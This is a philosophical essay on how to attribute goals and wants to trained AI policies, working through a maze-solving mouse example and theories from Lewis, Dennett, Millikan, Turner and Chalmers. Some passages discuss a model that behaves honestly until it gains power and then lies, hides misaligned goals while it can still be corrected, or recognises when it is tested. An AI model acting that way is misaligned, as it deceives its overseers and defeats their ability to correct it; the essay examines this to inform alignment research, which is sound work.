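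Even a single result has too many descriptions. Suppose the maze has 100 squares, the mouse can start on any of them, and it always finishes in the top right one. It also always finishes in the top row, in the right-hand half and in one of the four corners. A system that always ends up in some target set always ends up in every larger set containing it, and 2⁹⁹ sets of squares include the top right one. Requiring the target set to be smaller than the basin removes only one of them, the set of all 100 squares. Flint gives no threshold for how much smaller it has to be.

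Choosing the smallest set creates the opposite problem. If the mouse always arrives facing upwards, the smallest target includes facing upwards. At the extreme, *Defining optimization* notes, someone could claim that any system was optimising for the exact outcome it produced. The paper does not consider this a serious threat, but accepts that a good definition has to deal with it.

One reader, commenting on Filan's post, suggested penalizing descriptions for complexity, measured against the describer's own concepts. A layperson could then reasonably say that the liver looks after the body's health, while a medical scientist, who finds "detoxifies" a simple idea, would prefer that more specific description. The description the penalty selects therefore depends partly on who is describing the system.

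### Goals that nothing reaches

A salmon swimming towards the stream where it hatched has the same goal even if the stream has dried up. Okasha argues that no version of Nagel's approach explains how behaviour can have a goal that it does not achieve, or whose object does not exist. In *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior*, Nissen argues similarly that Wright's analysis cannot account for some behaviour directed at impossible goals. For example, someone who spends years trying to square the circle with ruler and compasses is not doing anything that tends to square it.

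Incompetence and malfunction also cause mismatches between outcomes and goals. A beginner who loses every game of chess still wants to win. Bedau observes that defective systems would be counted as directed at the wrong goal, because they are plastic and persistent with respect to the wrong state. A thermostat that reads three degrees too high will hold a room at 17 degrees when its owner has set it to 20, even through draughts and sunny afternoons.

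Filan later found that definitions based on comparison also exclude real optimisers. His *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* adapts a thought experiment that philosophers use to argue that people can be responsible for what they could not have avoided. In a version with the mouse, it walks to the cheese unaided, but a conveyor belt would carry it there if it ever stopped. The mouse would reach the cheese with or without its policy, so it does not count as optimising for cheese under these definitions, even though the belt never moves.

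Okasha notes that people often pursue something briefly and then do something else, so persistence is not a feature of all purposive human behaviour. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama argue that goal-directed behaviour involves more than compensating for disturbances. It also has a beginning that relates the action to a goal, and a meaningful end, which may be success or a coherent decision to give up.

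A natural repair is to count as goals the outcomes a system would reach under better conditions. For the salmon, this means imagining water in the stream. For a mouse that goes the wrong way because it has misread the maze, it means imagining that the maze is as the mouse believes, which brings back Stalnaker's clause about a world where the agent's beliefs are true. Incompetence is harder to handle this way, because imagining a more capable system may give it a goal it never had. A mouse that has stored only which turns to make has no target to plan toward, so anyone who imagines it planning well has to supply one.

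### Three changes to the maze

Experiments on the mouse can still rule out many candidate goals. If the mouse follows the cheese to the bottom left, that rules out every candidate that would send it to the top right, but its goal could still be cheese, yellow objects, or the square that the picture marks as holding cheese. If it goes to the top right instead, the result rules out only the combination of wanting cheese and having a correct belief about where it is.

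Adding a shorter route helps to distinguish means from ends. Suppose the mouse has always entered the cheese square from the left, and the experimenter opens a quicker way in from below. If the mouse takes the new route, it did not want the square to the left of the cheese for its own sake and was not repeating a stored path. If it keeps to the old route, its behavior is harder to interpret, because it may be following a habit, prefer that route or not have noticed the opening.

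Taking a short cut or a detour does not prove that the mouse plans. Okasha describes Portia spiders, which make long detours to reach their prey, even losing sight of it on the way, and seem to scan the ground before they set off. Experiments traced the behaviour to a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in the spider's field of vision.

To give the mouse a false belief, the experimenter can edit its picture of the maze to show cheese at the bottom left while the simulation keeps the real cheese at the top left. The mouse then goes to the empty bottom-left square from every starting point and around every wall, so the empty square is its goal if we judge by outcomes alone. When the experimenter corrects the picture, the mouse goes to the top left, so the empty square no longer counts as a goal. We can use Flint's terms to say that the system is not robust to changes in the picture. But to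 explain why the mouse went to that particular empty square, we need a state that represents where the cheese is, and such a state plays much of the role of a belief.

This test rules out neither wanting the cheese nor wanting the square that the picture marks, because the mouse will act the same way on either goal as long as the picture is its only source of information. If the mouse could also smell, and it kept searching after finding no smell of cheese at the marked square, that would count against the second goal.

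### Rivals that differ only later

In January 2025 the philosopher Marcus Arvan argued in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* that testing cannot rule out some rival accounts of an AI's goals. He compared "tell humans the truth" with telling the truth until the system gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and lying after that. Both fit all the data from before that date, and he concluded that no research could establish beforehand whether a model would misbehave. The date has since passed with no AI in power over humanity, but the same argument can be made with a later date.

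The problem arises even when the number of possible situations is finite, although Arvan relies on an unlimited number. A maze of 10 by 10 squares has 180 possible positions for walls between neighbouring squares, which gives 2¹⁸⁰ or about 10⁵⁴ arrangements. No experimenter will try more than a tiny fraction of them, and two candidate goals can match on that fraction but differ on the rest.

These are cases of underdetermination. A network with fixed weights already has some disposition to respond to an input dated next year, so Arvan's two functions describe its present dispositions differently. Sometimes it is easy to check which description is right. A policy π(a | h) can change its behaviour on a certain date only if something in the history h varies with the date. The mouse sees one picture at a time, with no clock and no count of earlier mazes, so it cannot want cheese for 10,000 mazes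 and the corner afterwards. A language model might find the date in its instructions, where a tester can write a false one. This is enough to test a rival function that depends only on the date. Arvan's rival function also depends on real power over people, which testers can only simulate, and he maintains that models can recognise when they are being tested.

The same reasoning would imply that nobody can know a bridge will stand next week. People trust bridges anyway, partly because the theory that a bridge will hold only until Tuesday is needlessly complicated, and partly because engineers know of nothing in the steel that would respond to the date. Both reasons can also be given for trained policies, but each assumes more than it does for bridges.

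Simplicity can rule out date-switching only if we specify a language for describing goals, because a description's length depends on the language. "Cheese until maze 10,000, then the corner" is longer than "cheese" in English, but someone could invent a language with a single word for it. The reply therefore assumes that some ways of describing the world are better than others, and that training favours policies that are simple in those terms. Training may also favour a simple goal that the engineers did not want, such as reaching the corner.

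The idea that a policy will switch its behavior on an arbitrary date is easy to dismiss as too complicated. Appealing to simplicity helps least when the switch would serve a purpose. "Behave well while people can still correct you" is a short rule, and a system with other aims would have a reason to follow it. Arvan makes this point when he says that hiding misaligned goals is the best strategy for achieving them.

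A mechanistic answer is to look inside the network. A policy that changes its target under some condition must contain something that detects the condition and something that redirects its behaviour, and both are present before the condition first occurs. Okasha thinks the most promising basis for real goal-directedness is an inner representation of the goal that helps cause the behaviour. For example, a system might compare a stored goal state with its present state and act to reduce the difference. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* likewise proposes intervening on a system to test whether it merely appears to have goals or has mechanisms that store and stabilise information about them.

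Arvan replies that evidence about a model's inner workings also comes from a small sample of situations. This reply has some merit, because researchers often work out what a component does by seeing which inputs activate it, and they can easily miss a component that has never been active. Inspection might still find the switch, since the weights that implement it are all available. But the answer from mechanism works only if researchers can understand enough of the network to notice such a switch, and if further training or stored memories do not add one later.

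It also assumes that we know what to look for. Filan wants a definition of optimisation that someone could apply to an algorithm without running it. In a later review of his own post, he wrote that nobody had produced one, as far as he knew.

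## Choosing between rival interpretations of the same behaviour

To search a network for its goal, we have to know what would make an inner state a desire for cheese rather than a desire for the corner. Interpretationists answer that a system's beliefs and desires are the ones that the best overall interpretation assigns to it. An interpretation assigns beliefs and desires together, and a good one makes sense of what the system does. But very different interpretations can make equally good sense of the same behaviour, so interpretationists also need a principled way to choose between them.

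### Three explanations of one turn

Suppose an experimenter blanks out the cheese in the mouse's picture. The mouse comes to a fork and turns right. If the expected utility of a turn is the chance of finding cheese that way multiplied by the utility of finding it there, at least three explanations fit the mouse's choice.

| Explanation | Chance of cheese (right, left) | Utility of cheese (right, left) | Expected utility (right, left) |
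|---|---|---|---|
| Wants cheese, thinks it is probably on the right | 0.8, 0.2 | 1, 1 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| Has no idea where the cheese is, but prefers it on the right | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.6, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| Hates cheese, thinks it is probably on the left | 0.2, 0.8 | −1, −1 | −0.2, −0.8 |

Turning right is better by 0.6 in every row. An observer who knew either what the mouse believed or what it wanted could rule out two of the rows. An observer who knows neither can always adjust the beliefs they attribute to the mouse to fit the desires, or the reverse. The gambles that decision theorists use to measure utility don't help, because the observer would need to know what odds the mouse thinks it is getting. A later section covers theorems about this ambiguity.

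More evidence makes the odd explanations harder to defend. Suppose the experimenter puts the cheese back in the picture, on the left, and the mouse now goes left. The third row's explanation, that the mouse hates cheese, still fits this behaviour, but only if the mouse has the strange belief that a picture of cheese on the left means the cheese is on the right.

### Solving for Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagined trying to find out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means by his words, starting from a complete physical description of him. The description covers every particle in his body, his whole past, and what he would do in circumstances that never arise. Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts determine the mental ones, rather than to propose a method for real investigators. He assumed that two Karls with the same physical facts could not differ in what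 they want. Since he counted Karl's past among those facts, this assumption leaves open whether two networks with the same weights but different histories could want different things.

Lewis listed six constraints on an interpretation, drawn from what everyone tacitly knows about people. Four mainly concern language. Of the other two, the Rationalization Principle requires the beliefs and wants attributed to the person being interpreted to give him good reasons for what his body does, so that the action he takes has the highest expected utility or is tied for it. The Principle of Charity requires representing him as believing and wanting what he ought to.

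*Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott 2023) argues that readers have relied too much on this one article by Lewis, and reconstructs a fuller theory from his later writings. In a simplified version, a probability function P and a utility function U fit Karl if, whatever evidence e he received, he would then do what maximises expected utility given U and the updated probabilities P(· | e). The test covers evidence he never gets, so an interpretation of a policy π(a | h), which fixes a response to every history h, has to make sense of the whole policy and not only its training record. Elliott also stresses that Lewis asked for "near-enough" rationality, so Karl can still have beliefs if he does a few silly things.

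In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Donald Davidson argued that an interpreter has to work out what a speaker's sentences mean and what the speaker believes at the same time, because evidence about either depends on the other. His method starts from speech, so it can't be applied to a maze-solving mouse, which utters no sentences.

Daniel Dennett's standard for having beliefs and wants is much less demanding. We take the "intentional stance" towards something when we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. People do this with a chess program when they expect it to defend its queen. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail really does have beliefs and wants. The mouse would meet this standard to the extent that "it wants the cheese" predicts its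 routes.

Even an interpreter with all the physical facts would have difficulty applying decision theory. Its representation theorems show that if an agent's preferences are orderly enough, an interpreter can deduce probabilities and utilities from them. But Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that a preference for tea over coffee is already a mental state about tea and coffee. Before applying a theorem to the mouse, the interpreter has to decide whether it chose "right", "towards the cheese" or "towards the corner", which was the original question. They argue that existing decision theories leave the interpretation open, do not apply to ordinary people, or need information that an interpreter with only the physical facts could not have.

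### The saucer of mud

A man fills a kettle, makes a cup of tea and drinks it. An interpreter proposes that he wants a saucer of mud for its own sake and believes that boiling a kettle is the way to get one. The man shows no surprise at the tea, so the interpreter adds that he believes the tea is mud. He pushes away a saucer of real mud, so the interpreter adds that he believes it is something else. Each new observation requires another odd belief, and the interpreter can always supply one.

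Anscombe used a saucer of mud as an example of something nobody could intelligibly want without some further reason. Lewis agreed in a 1994 paper, quoted by Elliott, that "a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible". As Elliott explains, Lewis expected the requirement of fit to leave the content of beliefs and wants badly underdetermined, because a strange set of wants (U) can always be matched with a strange set of beliefs (P). He therefore added a second set of principles that favour some contents over others regardless of how well they fit.

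Some rival interpretations are odd in a subtler way. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson describe an objection from J. R. G. Williams about "bubble interpretations", on which an agent gives almost no credence to events outside its immediate surroundings and does not care about them. On such an interpretation, a woman who posts a letter to her sister cares about the envelope dropping into the box but not about her sister.

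Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese wherever an experimenter puts it. It might still hate cheese but misread every picture as showing the cheese somewhere else, so that it reaches the cheese while trying to avoid it. Moving the cheese again cannot refute this interpretation, because the supposed misreading changes to match. Whether the mouse wants the cheese or the corner is mostly a question of which interpretation fits its behaviour better, and new mazes can test that. The interpretation on which it hates cheese is a better candidate for real indeterminacy, because no maze can distinguish it from the ordinary interpretation that the mouse wants cheese.

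### Charity

The principle of charity rules out the interpretation on which the mouse hates cheese, because a mouse that sees cheese on the left ought to believe that there is cheese on the left, and this interpretation has it always concluding the opposite. Lewis preferred a version of the principle that allows for differences in circumstances. On his version, there should be some common way of learning from evidence that would lead us to our beliefs given our evidence, and lead Karl, the person being interpreted, to his beliefs given his. There should also be some common set of basic values that would give us our wants given our beliefs, and Karl his wants given his. The match need only be approximate, since Karl's upbringing may, for example, have given him a taste for raw eel.

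The principle of charity is less helpful with a mouse that walks past cheese in plain view to reach the top right corner. A charitable reading of its beliefs suggests that it knows where the cheese is and wants something else, while a charitable reading of its wants suggests that it is after cheese, a sensible thing for a mouse to want, but is confused about where the cheese is. Lewis admitted that such conflicts can leave wants indeterminate, because when nothing satisfies all the constraints perfectly, different ways of balancing them can lead to different compromises. He gave the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example.

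Critics also object that charity depends on the interpreter. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson note that three interpreters with different values would interpret the same person differently. McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, denies that ascribing beliefs requires charity. He argues that if Davidson were right that interpretation is charitable by nature, traditional doubts about whether we know anything of the outside world would not arise, which he considers absurd.

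Williams (2023), in *Affect, desire and interpretation*, defends a version of interpretationism on which the correct interpretation is the one that gives an agent the best reasons, including moral reasons, for what it believes and does. It may be reasonable to presume that human beings have good moral reasons, but an operator who wants to know whether an AI system shares human values cannot begin by presuming that it does. Williams can reply that the presumption mainly breaks ties between interpretations that fit equally well. But if a system behaves well from bad motives, the operator's evidence will fit good and bad motives equally well, and the presumption will lead the operator to attribute good ones.

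### Natural contents

Lewis also ruled out contents that are too gerrymandered. In one of his examples, which Elliott repeats, a person has a basic desire for a long life unless he was born on a Monday, in which case he wants a life that lasts an even number of weeks. Such a desire might fit everything the person does, but a long life is a more natural thing to want, so Lewis would attribute that desire instead.

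Unlike the appeal to short descriptions, this constraint does not depend on the interpreter's language, because on Lewis's view some properties are more natural than others however anyone describes them. It therefore rules out the goal "cheese until maze 10,000, then the corner" in any language. It doesn't settle whether the goal is cheese or the corner, though, because neither is gerrymandered.

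A preference for contents that look natural to us may also be a poor guide to trained networks, which nobody built to sort the world as people do. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers describes how researchers broke down the activity of a language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, into 34 million features, some of which seemed to correspond to things like Rwanda or the Golden Gate Bridge. When Claude itself interpreted the features, just under half seemed interpretable. The rest might be noise or artefacts of the method, but they might also be properties that are useful to the network and that people have no word for. If so, the preference would lead us to misdescribe what the network responds to.

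Elliott thinks that commentators have overemphasised naturalness and that it is not essential to Lewis's view. Lewis had no proof that charity and naturalness together would always single out one interpretation. Instead, he held as a "credo" that if someone proved that two interpretations could both satisfy every known constraint perfectly while differing over beliefs or wants, this would show that we had not yet found all the constraints. McCarthy agrees that Lewis's and Davidson's constraints allow many incompatible interpretations, but claims that a modest set of further principles would remove the indeterminacy.

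### Living with a tie

Dennett saw less need for further constraints. He accepted that two interpreters might attribute different beliefs and wants to someone and predict that person about equally well, with nothing left to discover that would show which of them was right. He illustrated this with a small crossword puzzle that has two complete solutions. Such puzzles are hard to construct, and become harder as more words have to cross. Interpreting a person's life is like solving an enormous crossword, so rival interpretations should be rare and should mostly agree.

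Behaviour rules out fewer interpretations when a system does very little. Many could fit a mouse that has four possible moves and one kind of maze. Fewer should fit a language agent that writes programs, answers questions and explains itself, because each interpretation has to account for all of that behaviour.

Whether a tie is harmless also depends on how the interpretations will be used. If two of them predict the same behaviour from the mouse in every possible maze, choosing the wrong one could still lead engineers to make the wrong repair. Engineers who think the mouse wants cheese and misreads the picture will work on its vision, while those who think it reads the picture correctly and wants the corner will change what they reward. For the choice to make no practical difference to an engineer, the interpretations would also have to predict the same effects from retraining the network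 or altering its internals. Even then, the choice could matter to someone who thought that a policy's wants deserved to be satisfied.

Lewis reduced ties differently, by interpreting a kind of thing instead of an individual. His *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) describes a model of pocket calculator in which a certain hardware state stores a particular number. In one defective calculator, the state does not play its usual role. Lewis argued that it still stores that number, because that is what it does in calculators of that model. By the same reasoning, if most members of Karl's kind want fame when they are in a certain state, then Karl wants fame when he is in it, even if it has unusual effects in him.

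It is hard to say what a trained policy's kind would be. Copies of one network share every state, so comparing them adds no information. Two networks trained on the same mazes from different random initial weights may have no recognisable states in common. Lewis anticipated a similar problem, and said that if people's hardware varied enough, Karl's kind might contain only Karl and the versions of him that might have existed. If several interpretations remained tied for best, he suggested that we could say either that Karl has only the wants they all assign him, or that he has every want that any of them assigns him.

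### Feelings as evidence

Another way to choose between interpretations that fit the same behaviour is to require them to fit other facts too. Williams adds facts about feelings, to solve a problem about strength of desire. Adding 10 to all of an agent's utilities, or doubling them, leaves every choice the agent makes unchanged. In Williams's example, Bob hates nearly everything and always picks the least bad option, while Bob* loves nearly everything and always picks the best, and both make the same choices. Bob* surely wants to go running more than Bob does, but their choices don't show this difference.

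Williams argues that Bob and Bob* differ in that Bob's experiences are unpleasant and those of Bob* are pleasant. He proposes a norm of rationality on which any pleasant or unpleasant feeling that comes with the belief that p should match, in direction and strength, one's desire for p or aversion to p for its own sake. The norm doesn't specify whether the feeling or the desire should change when they don't match. Someone who enjoys other people's suffering, for example, should stop enjoying it, not start wanting it. An interpretation that gave Bob* the desires of Bob would make him violate this norm, so that interpretation should be rejected.

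Feelings could in principle help to decide between cheese and corner, though Williams did not have such choices in mind. If a mouse felt pleased when it found cheese away from the corner, and felt nothing when it reached a corner without cheese, that would favour cheese as its goal. But Williams's solution depends on felt experience, and no one knows whether a policy feels anything. A researcher could instead measure something like the network's own estimate of how well an attempt is going. In every training maze the cheese is in the corner, so the estimate would be high there and could not distinguish the two goals until someone moved the cheese. It would then be useful evidence, but of the same sort as the mouse's route.

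### What a want was selected for

The tie-breakers discussed so far mostly concern what a system is like now, but some philosophers think that a state's function depends on its past. A heart both pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped earlier animals with hearts to survive and so explains why there are hearts today. Ruth Millikan built a theory of mental content on this idea. David Papineau, who defended a similar theory, held that a desire is for whatever result it has the biological function of producing.

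Appealing to selection history rules out the interpretation on which people go to the kettle because they want a saucer of mud, and it does so without relying on anyone's sense of what is intelligible. The states that send people to the kettle exist because they got earlier people something to drink, not because they got them saucers of mud. Similarly, frogs have a certain pattern of brain activity because it carried information about flies in their ancestors. The pattern therefore represents flies, even if an interpreter can make a perverse alternative fit the frog's behaviour.

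Butlin argues that training can give a network's features functions, since learning from feedback, like natural selection, preserves features because of their effects. Engineers can also record a network's training history in far more detail than biologists can reconstruct a frog's evolution.

The mouse's training history, however, seems to fit both interpretations equally well, just as its behaviour does, because every turn that training strengthened had led to both the cheese and the corner. A defender of functional accounts can reply with Elliott Sober's distinction between the property a process selects for and other properties that accompany it. His example is a child's toy that sorts balls by size as they drop through graded holes. If all the smallest balls are green, green balls collect at the bottom, but the toy still selects for size. Similarly, the first team's code checked for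 cheese and not for corners, so its mouse was selected for reaching cheese. The second team's mouse was selected for reaching the corner.

This gives a definite answer, but it has the drawback, already noted for Millikan, that two identical networks have different goals. Her defenders can accept that, since a banknote and a perfect forgery also differ only in where they came from. But people wanted to know the mouse's goal in order to predict where it would go once the cheese moved, and both mice will go to the same place. If that place is the top right corner, then on this view the first team's mouse wants cheese and is malfunctioning, but this only tells the engineers what they rewarded, which they already knew.

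### Wants and reward

Fred Dretske's theory is based on how the individual learned. Butlin illustrates its conditions with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system has a state that occurs when red pellets are in view. The bird learns to peck when in that state, partly because the state correlates with red pellets. The state then becomes an indicator of pellets, and the pecking it causes is an action. For Dretske, wants are the states that make some results rewarding. Thirst makes water rewarding for a rat, so a thirsty rat wants water.

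Timothy Schroeder developed this into a theory of desire based on the brain's reward system. On his view, to want something for its own sake is to represent it in a way that helps produce the signal the brain learns from. Action and pleasure are typical effects of wanting, not wanting itself. This explains how the radio man could keep turning on radios without wanting them on, since the result might never count as a reward for him.

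Whether the theory gives the mouse any wants during training depends on whether the engineers' code, which produces the learning signal, counts as part of the mouse. If it does, the first system wanted cheese during training and the second wanted the corner. But the code stops running when training ends, so the finished mouse no longer learns from anything and would have no wants. If the code was never part of the mouse, the mouse never wanted anything. Either way, we can't use the theory to work out what the finished mouse wants.

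Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a network trained on labelled pictures, has internal patterns that go with pandas and has learned to output "panda" because they do, yet it pursues nothing. It lacks the sensitivity to consequences that Butlin requires of an agent. He contrasts it with a system that learned to play Atari games by a method called Q-learning. Such a system keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step it moves the estimate in the direction of an error:

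error = R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received, γ is a discount on later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new state. Suppose γ is 0.9 and all the estimates start at 0. When a mouse trained this way first steps onto the cheese, the error for that step is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the estimate for the step rises towards 1. Once that estimate reaches 1, the error for the step before is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, so the estimate for the earlier step also rises, even though that step earns no reward. Value spreads back along the route in this way, and the mouse comes to take early steps because of what they make possible later.

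Butlin's account depends on a system's history, so a network trained by supervised learning to copy a reinforcement learner exactly would not be an agent, even though it behaved identically. A reinforcement learner whose weights no longer change would still be an agent. He says he is not trying to capture what separates goal-directed behaviour from habit in animals. His account therefore gives us a reason to think the mouse has some goal, but doesn't help us choose between the cheese and the corner. It explains the mouse's moves by their contribution to reward, which makes reward itself another candidate goal.

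In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner rejects the interpretation that the agent's goal is reward. He argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that an agent does not come to aim at reward merely because reward shaped it. For example, the mouse's input is a picture of walls and cheese. The +1 goes to the training algorithm, so nothing in that input corresponds to the reward.

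*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* extends the argument to agents that plan by predicting the consequences of their actions. The essay compares such a system to an agent with desires and a demon that edits them. When a reward is higher or lower than the agent expected, the demon changes the desirability of whatever the agent has in mind. The demon does not understand the world, so it has to guess what deserves the credit. The agent ends up wanting the things that got the credit, which might be food, friendship or, occasionally, the reward signal. Together, the agent and the demon maximise reward, but the agent alone generally does not aim at it.

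According to the essay, a learner tends to keep crediting a reward to the first thing that predicts it well. A simple model shows how this might determine whether the mouse pursues cheese or the corner. Suppose the mouse expects a reward equal to the sum of two weights, one for cheese and one for being in the corner, and each error changes both weights equally. If both start at 0, they rise together until each is 0.5 and their sum matches the reward of 1. But if the mouse had already learned about cheese in mazes where the cheese was in various places, the cheese weight would start at 1, so the error would be 0 and the corner weight would stay at 0. The later training is the same in both cases, but the resulting mice would act differently once someone moved the cheese. History can therefore help to explain a goal, as long as it includes the order of learning and the network's starting point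 as well as the reward function.

One reply to Turner, from researchers who expect some trained systems to seek reward, starts from his own observation that training strengthens anything that always accompanies reward. A system that understood it was in training and aimed for a high score would also get high scores, so training would strengthen that aim along with the others. This doesn't show that reward-seeking will prevail over other aims, but it means reward remains a possible goal for any system that can represent it.

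Another reply is that engineers sometimes build the pursuit of reward into an algorithm. Butlin describes one called R-Max, which keeps one table of the reward it expects in each state and another of where each action leads, then searches a fixed number of steps ahead for the most rewarding sequence of actions. Strictly, R-Max aims at the entries in its reward table, though it is natural to say that it aims at reward. If engineers stopped the learning and then changed the reward function, it would keep pursuing the old rewards.

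### Functions in use

An abstract for a 2026 conference talk, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, proposes to base an AI system's functions on its present use instead of its training history. A system has the "deployment function" of doing whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A chatbot that a company uses to answer factual questions has that function even if its developers trained it only to predict the next word. A part's function is whatever it contributes to that task, even if the engineers don't know about the part. For example, Roman concrete resists seawater because certain minerals in it form tiny plates. According to the abstract, forming plates was the minerals' function, although no Roman could have known it.

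The proposal concerns what a network's internal states represent, and it suits researchers who want to know why a system fails at its current task. If a state in the mouse helps the mouse find cheese by tracking where the cheese is, then the state represents cheese, and it misrepresents when it responds to an empty corner.

A theory of function based on users' intentions is less promising as a theory of what a policy wants. One customer might use a network-controlled mouse to fetch cheese and another might use it to test whether corners are reachable, so the same network would have two functions at once. A policy's goal can also differ from the purpose its users have for it, and users often worry about this. For example, a system that people use to summarise documents has the function of summarising them. If it also had its own aim, the theory would not reveal it.

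### A log of what a system thinks

Chalmers wants to make interpretation practical. Lewis's interpreter knew more about Karl than anyone could, but engineers can read every weight and activation in a network. Chalmers therefore proposes starting from these computational facts and relevant facts about the environment, and solving for the system's attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside or having the goal that a game ends in a win. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough, because a system with the concepts of killing and humans active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". To avoid arguments about whether machines have minds, he allows "generalized" attitudes that even a thermostat could have.

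His long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most important attitudes. His sample log for a chess program lists the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. More ambitious versions would add the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanisms that produce it.

Existing methods are better at identifying beliefs than goals. In work that Chalmers describes, researchers trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained a simpler program, called a probe, to identify the position of the pieces from the network's activity. When they altered the activity so that the probe's output would show a white piece in place of a black one, the network made moves that suited the altered board. But they could train the probe only because they already knew the true position.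 Nobody has an independent record of a network's goals to train a probe on, and Chalmers says it is not obvious how to extend the method without one.

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, the conference abstract cited earlier on indeterminacy, replies to this proposal. If interpretationism is right, several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may satisfy every constraint equally well. In that case, there would be no unique sequence of attitudes to log, and the log's contents would depend on choices the interpreter made beforehand. The abstract concludes that we must either give up interpretationism or find and justify stricter constraints.

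We can easily write a rival to the chess log in which the program wants to lose and judges with credence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will lose. This log fits all the program's moves if the program is wrong about chess in a sufficiently systematic way. However, Chalmers can use evidence beyond behaviour. He accepts that theories based on how a state is used often leave its content indeterminate, and notes that many philosophers now combine use with the information a state carries. If the state that the rival log labels "I will lose" reliably occurs in positions that the program goes on to win, that is evidence against the label.

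Information is less help when two things have always occurred together, as cheese and the corner did in training. In that case, a log could record only what the best interpretations share, as Lewis suggested, or it could list every candidate and mark the entry as unsettled. A log could be useful without being unique. Lewis compared assigning contents to mental states with assigning numbers to temperatures, where 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit describe the same room. Two logs could be equivalent in the same way if a rule translated one into the other and both led to the same expectations. "Wants cheese and reads the picture correctly" and "hates cheese and reads it backwards" may be such a pair. "Wants cheese" and "wants the corner" are not equivalent if the mouse reads the picture correctly, because they lead an operator to expect different routes as soon as the cheese moves.

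## Policies whose behaviour does not divide into separate wants

Engineers can list a policy's goals, or remove one, only if its wants are distinct from one another and from the rest of what it does. People usually assume that human wants are. But a network might go to the cheese in every maze without containing anything we could identify as its want for cheese. Philosophers disagree about whether such a network would want cheese.

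### Alice's two reasons

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, imagine that Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant. She believes she can do either at her office, and she goes there. According to common sense, there is a fact about which want made her go. Both may have, or only the want to talk to her assistant may have, even though wanting to send e-mail would have made her go if she had not wanted to talk to him.

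Ramsey and colleagues use "propositional modularity" for the assumption that a belief or want is a state that has content, can cause behaviour and other mental states, and is functionally discrete, so that a person can gain or lose it on its own. Henry, for example, may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, thinks this needs qualifying, since someone who forgets that he unplugged the phone also stops believing that he unplugged something. She accepts that common sense assumes something close to it.

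Smith's and Stalnaker's formulas require only a disposition, and one physical basis can support many dispositions, so different wants need not be separate states. The demand for separate states comes from how people use wants after attributing them. We cite one want and not another to explain why Alice went out, and an engineer who tries to stop the mouse seeking corners without making it worse at mazes assumes that the two can be changed separately.

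### Seventeen sentences

Ramsey and colleagues built a small neural network, Network A, to show how a system could store information without discrete states. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it on coded sentences such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs" until its output was above 0.9 for each of ten true sentences and below 0.1 for each of six false ones. It also classified some new sentences correctly, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales".

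A network of this size has 68 connection weights and five biases, which are numbers added to the units' inputs. None of these 73 numbers stores "Dogs have fur" by itself. Many contribute to each answer, and each helps encode many sentences. Ramsey and colleagues therefore think it makes no sense to ask whether the network's information about dogs' fur contributed to its answer about fish.

They then trained Network B on the same sentences plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". B differed from A in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the extra sentence. If the networks stored sentences one at a time, B would have matched A except for one extra entry.

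They conclude that if human memory works like this, and the model describes psychology and not merely the hardware underneath, then beliefs do not exist, just as phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, does not. They say the argument extends to wants, but they take no position on whether human memory does work like this. The starting point is less doubtful for a trained policy, because its behaviour does come from weights that training adjusted together. It remains open whether those weights contain discrete states that are hard to see.

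Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested a reply that suits functional accounts. A belief could be the network's disposition to produce a certain pattern of activity when it receives a certain sentence, which it has even while processing something else. Ramsey and colleagues answer that these dispositions are inseparable in a network like A, so nobody can say that one was active on some occasion while another was not.

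Egan accepts that the network has no discrete parts but denies that this matters. She argues that a state spread across a network can still cause things, and that what is discrete in one science need not be discrete in the science below it. For example, geneticists can say that a gene causes sickle cell anaemia even if the complex of molecules that makes up the gene has no distinct role in biochemistry. She also cites a simple network, described by Forster and Saidel, in which one can add or delete a single representation even though it is spread across the network.

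Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a hidden code would seriously undermine their argument. With such a code, a word processor can delete a sentence cleanly even when the sentence is scattered over many memory addresses. They thought critics had to show that networks were likely to contain one. The Othello network that Chalmers describes is some evidence of such a code, since researchers could edit a single piece on its internal board. But that board was a passing state of activity, and more like a belief than a want. The example shows that a state can be both spread out and separable, but it does not establish how often trained policies have separable wants.

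### Stored responses

In 1981 Block imagined a machine that could hold an hour's typed conversation as well as a person. Its designers had stored every sensible conversation of that length. When someone typed a remark, the machine found a stored conversation that began with everything typed so far and printed the next line. Block denied that the machine was intelligent and concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour.

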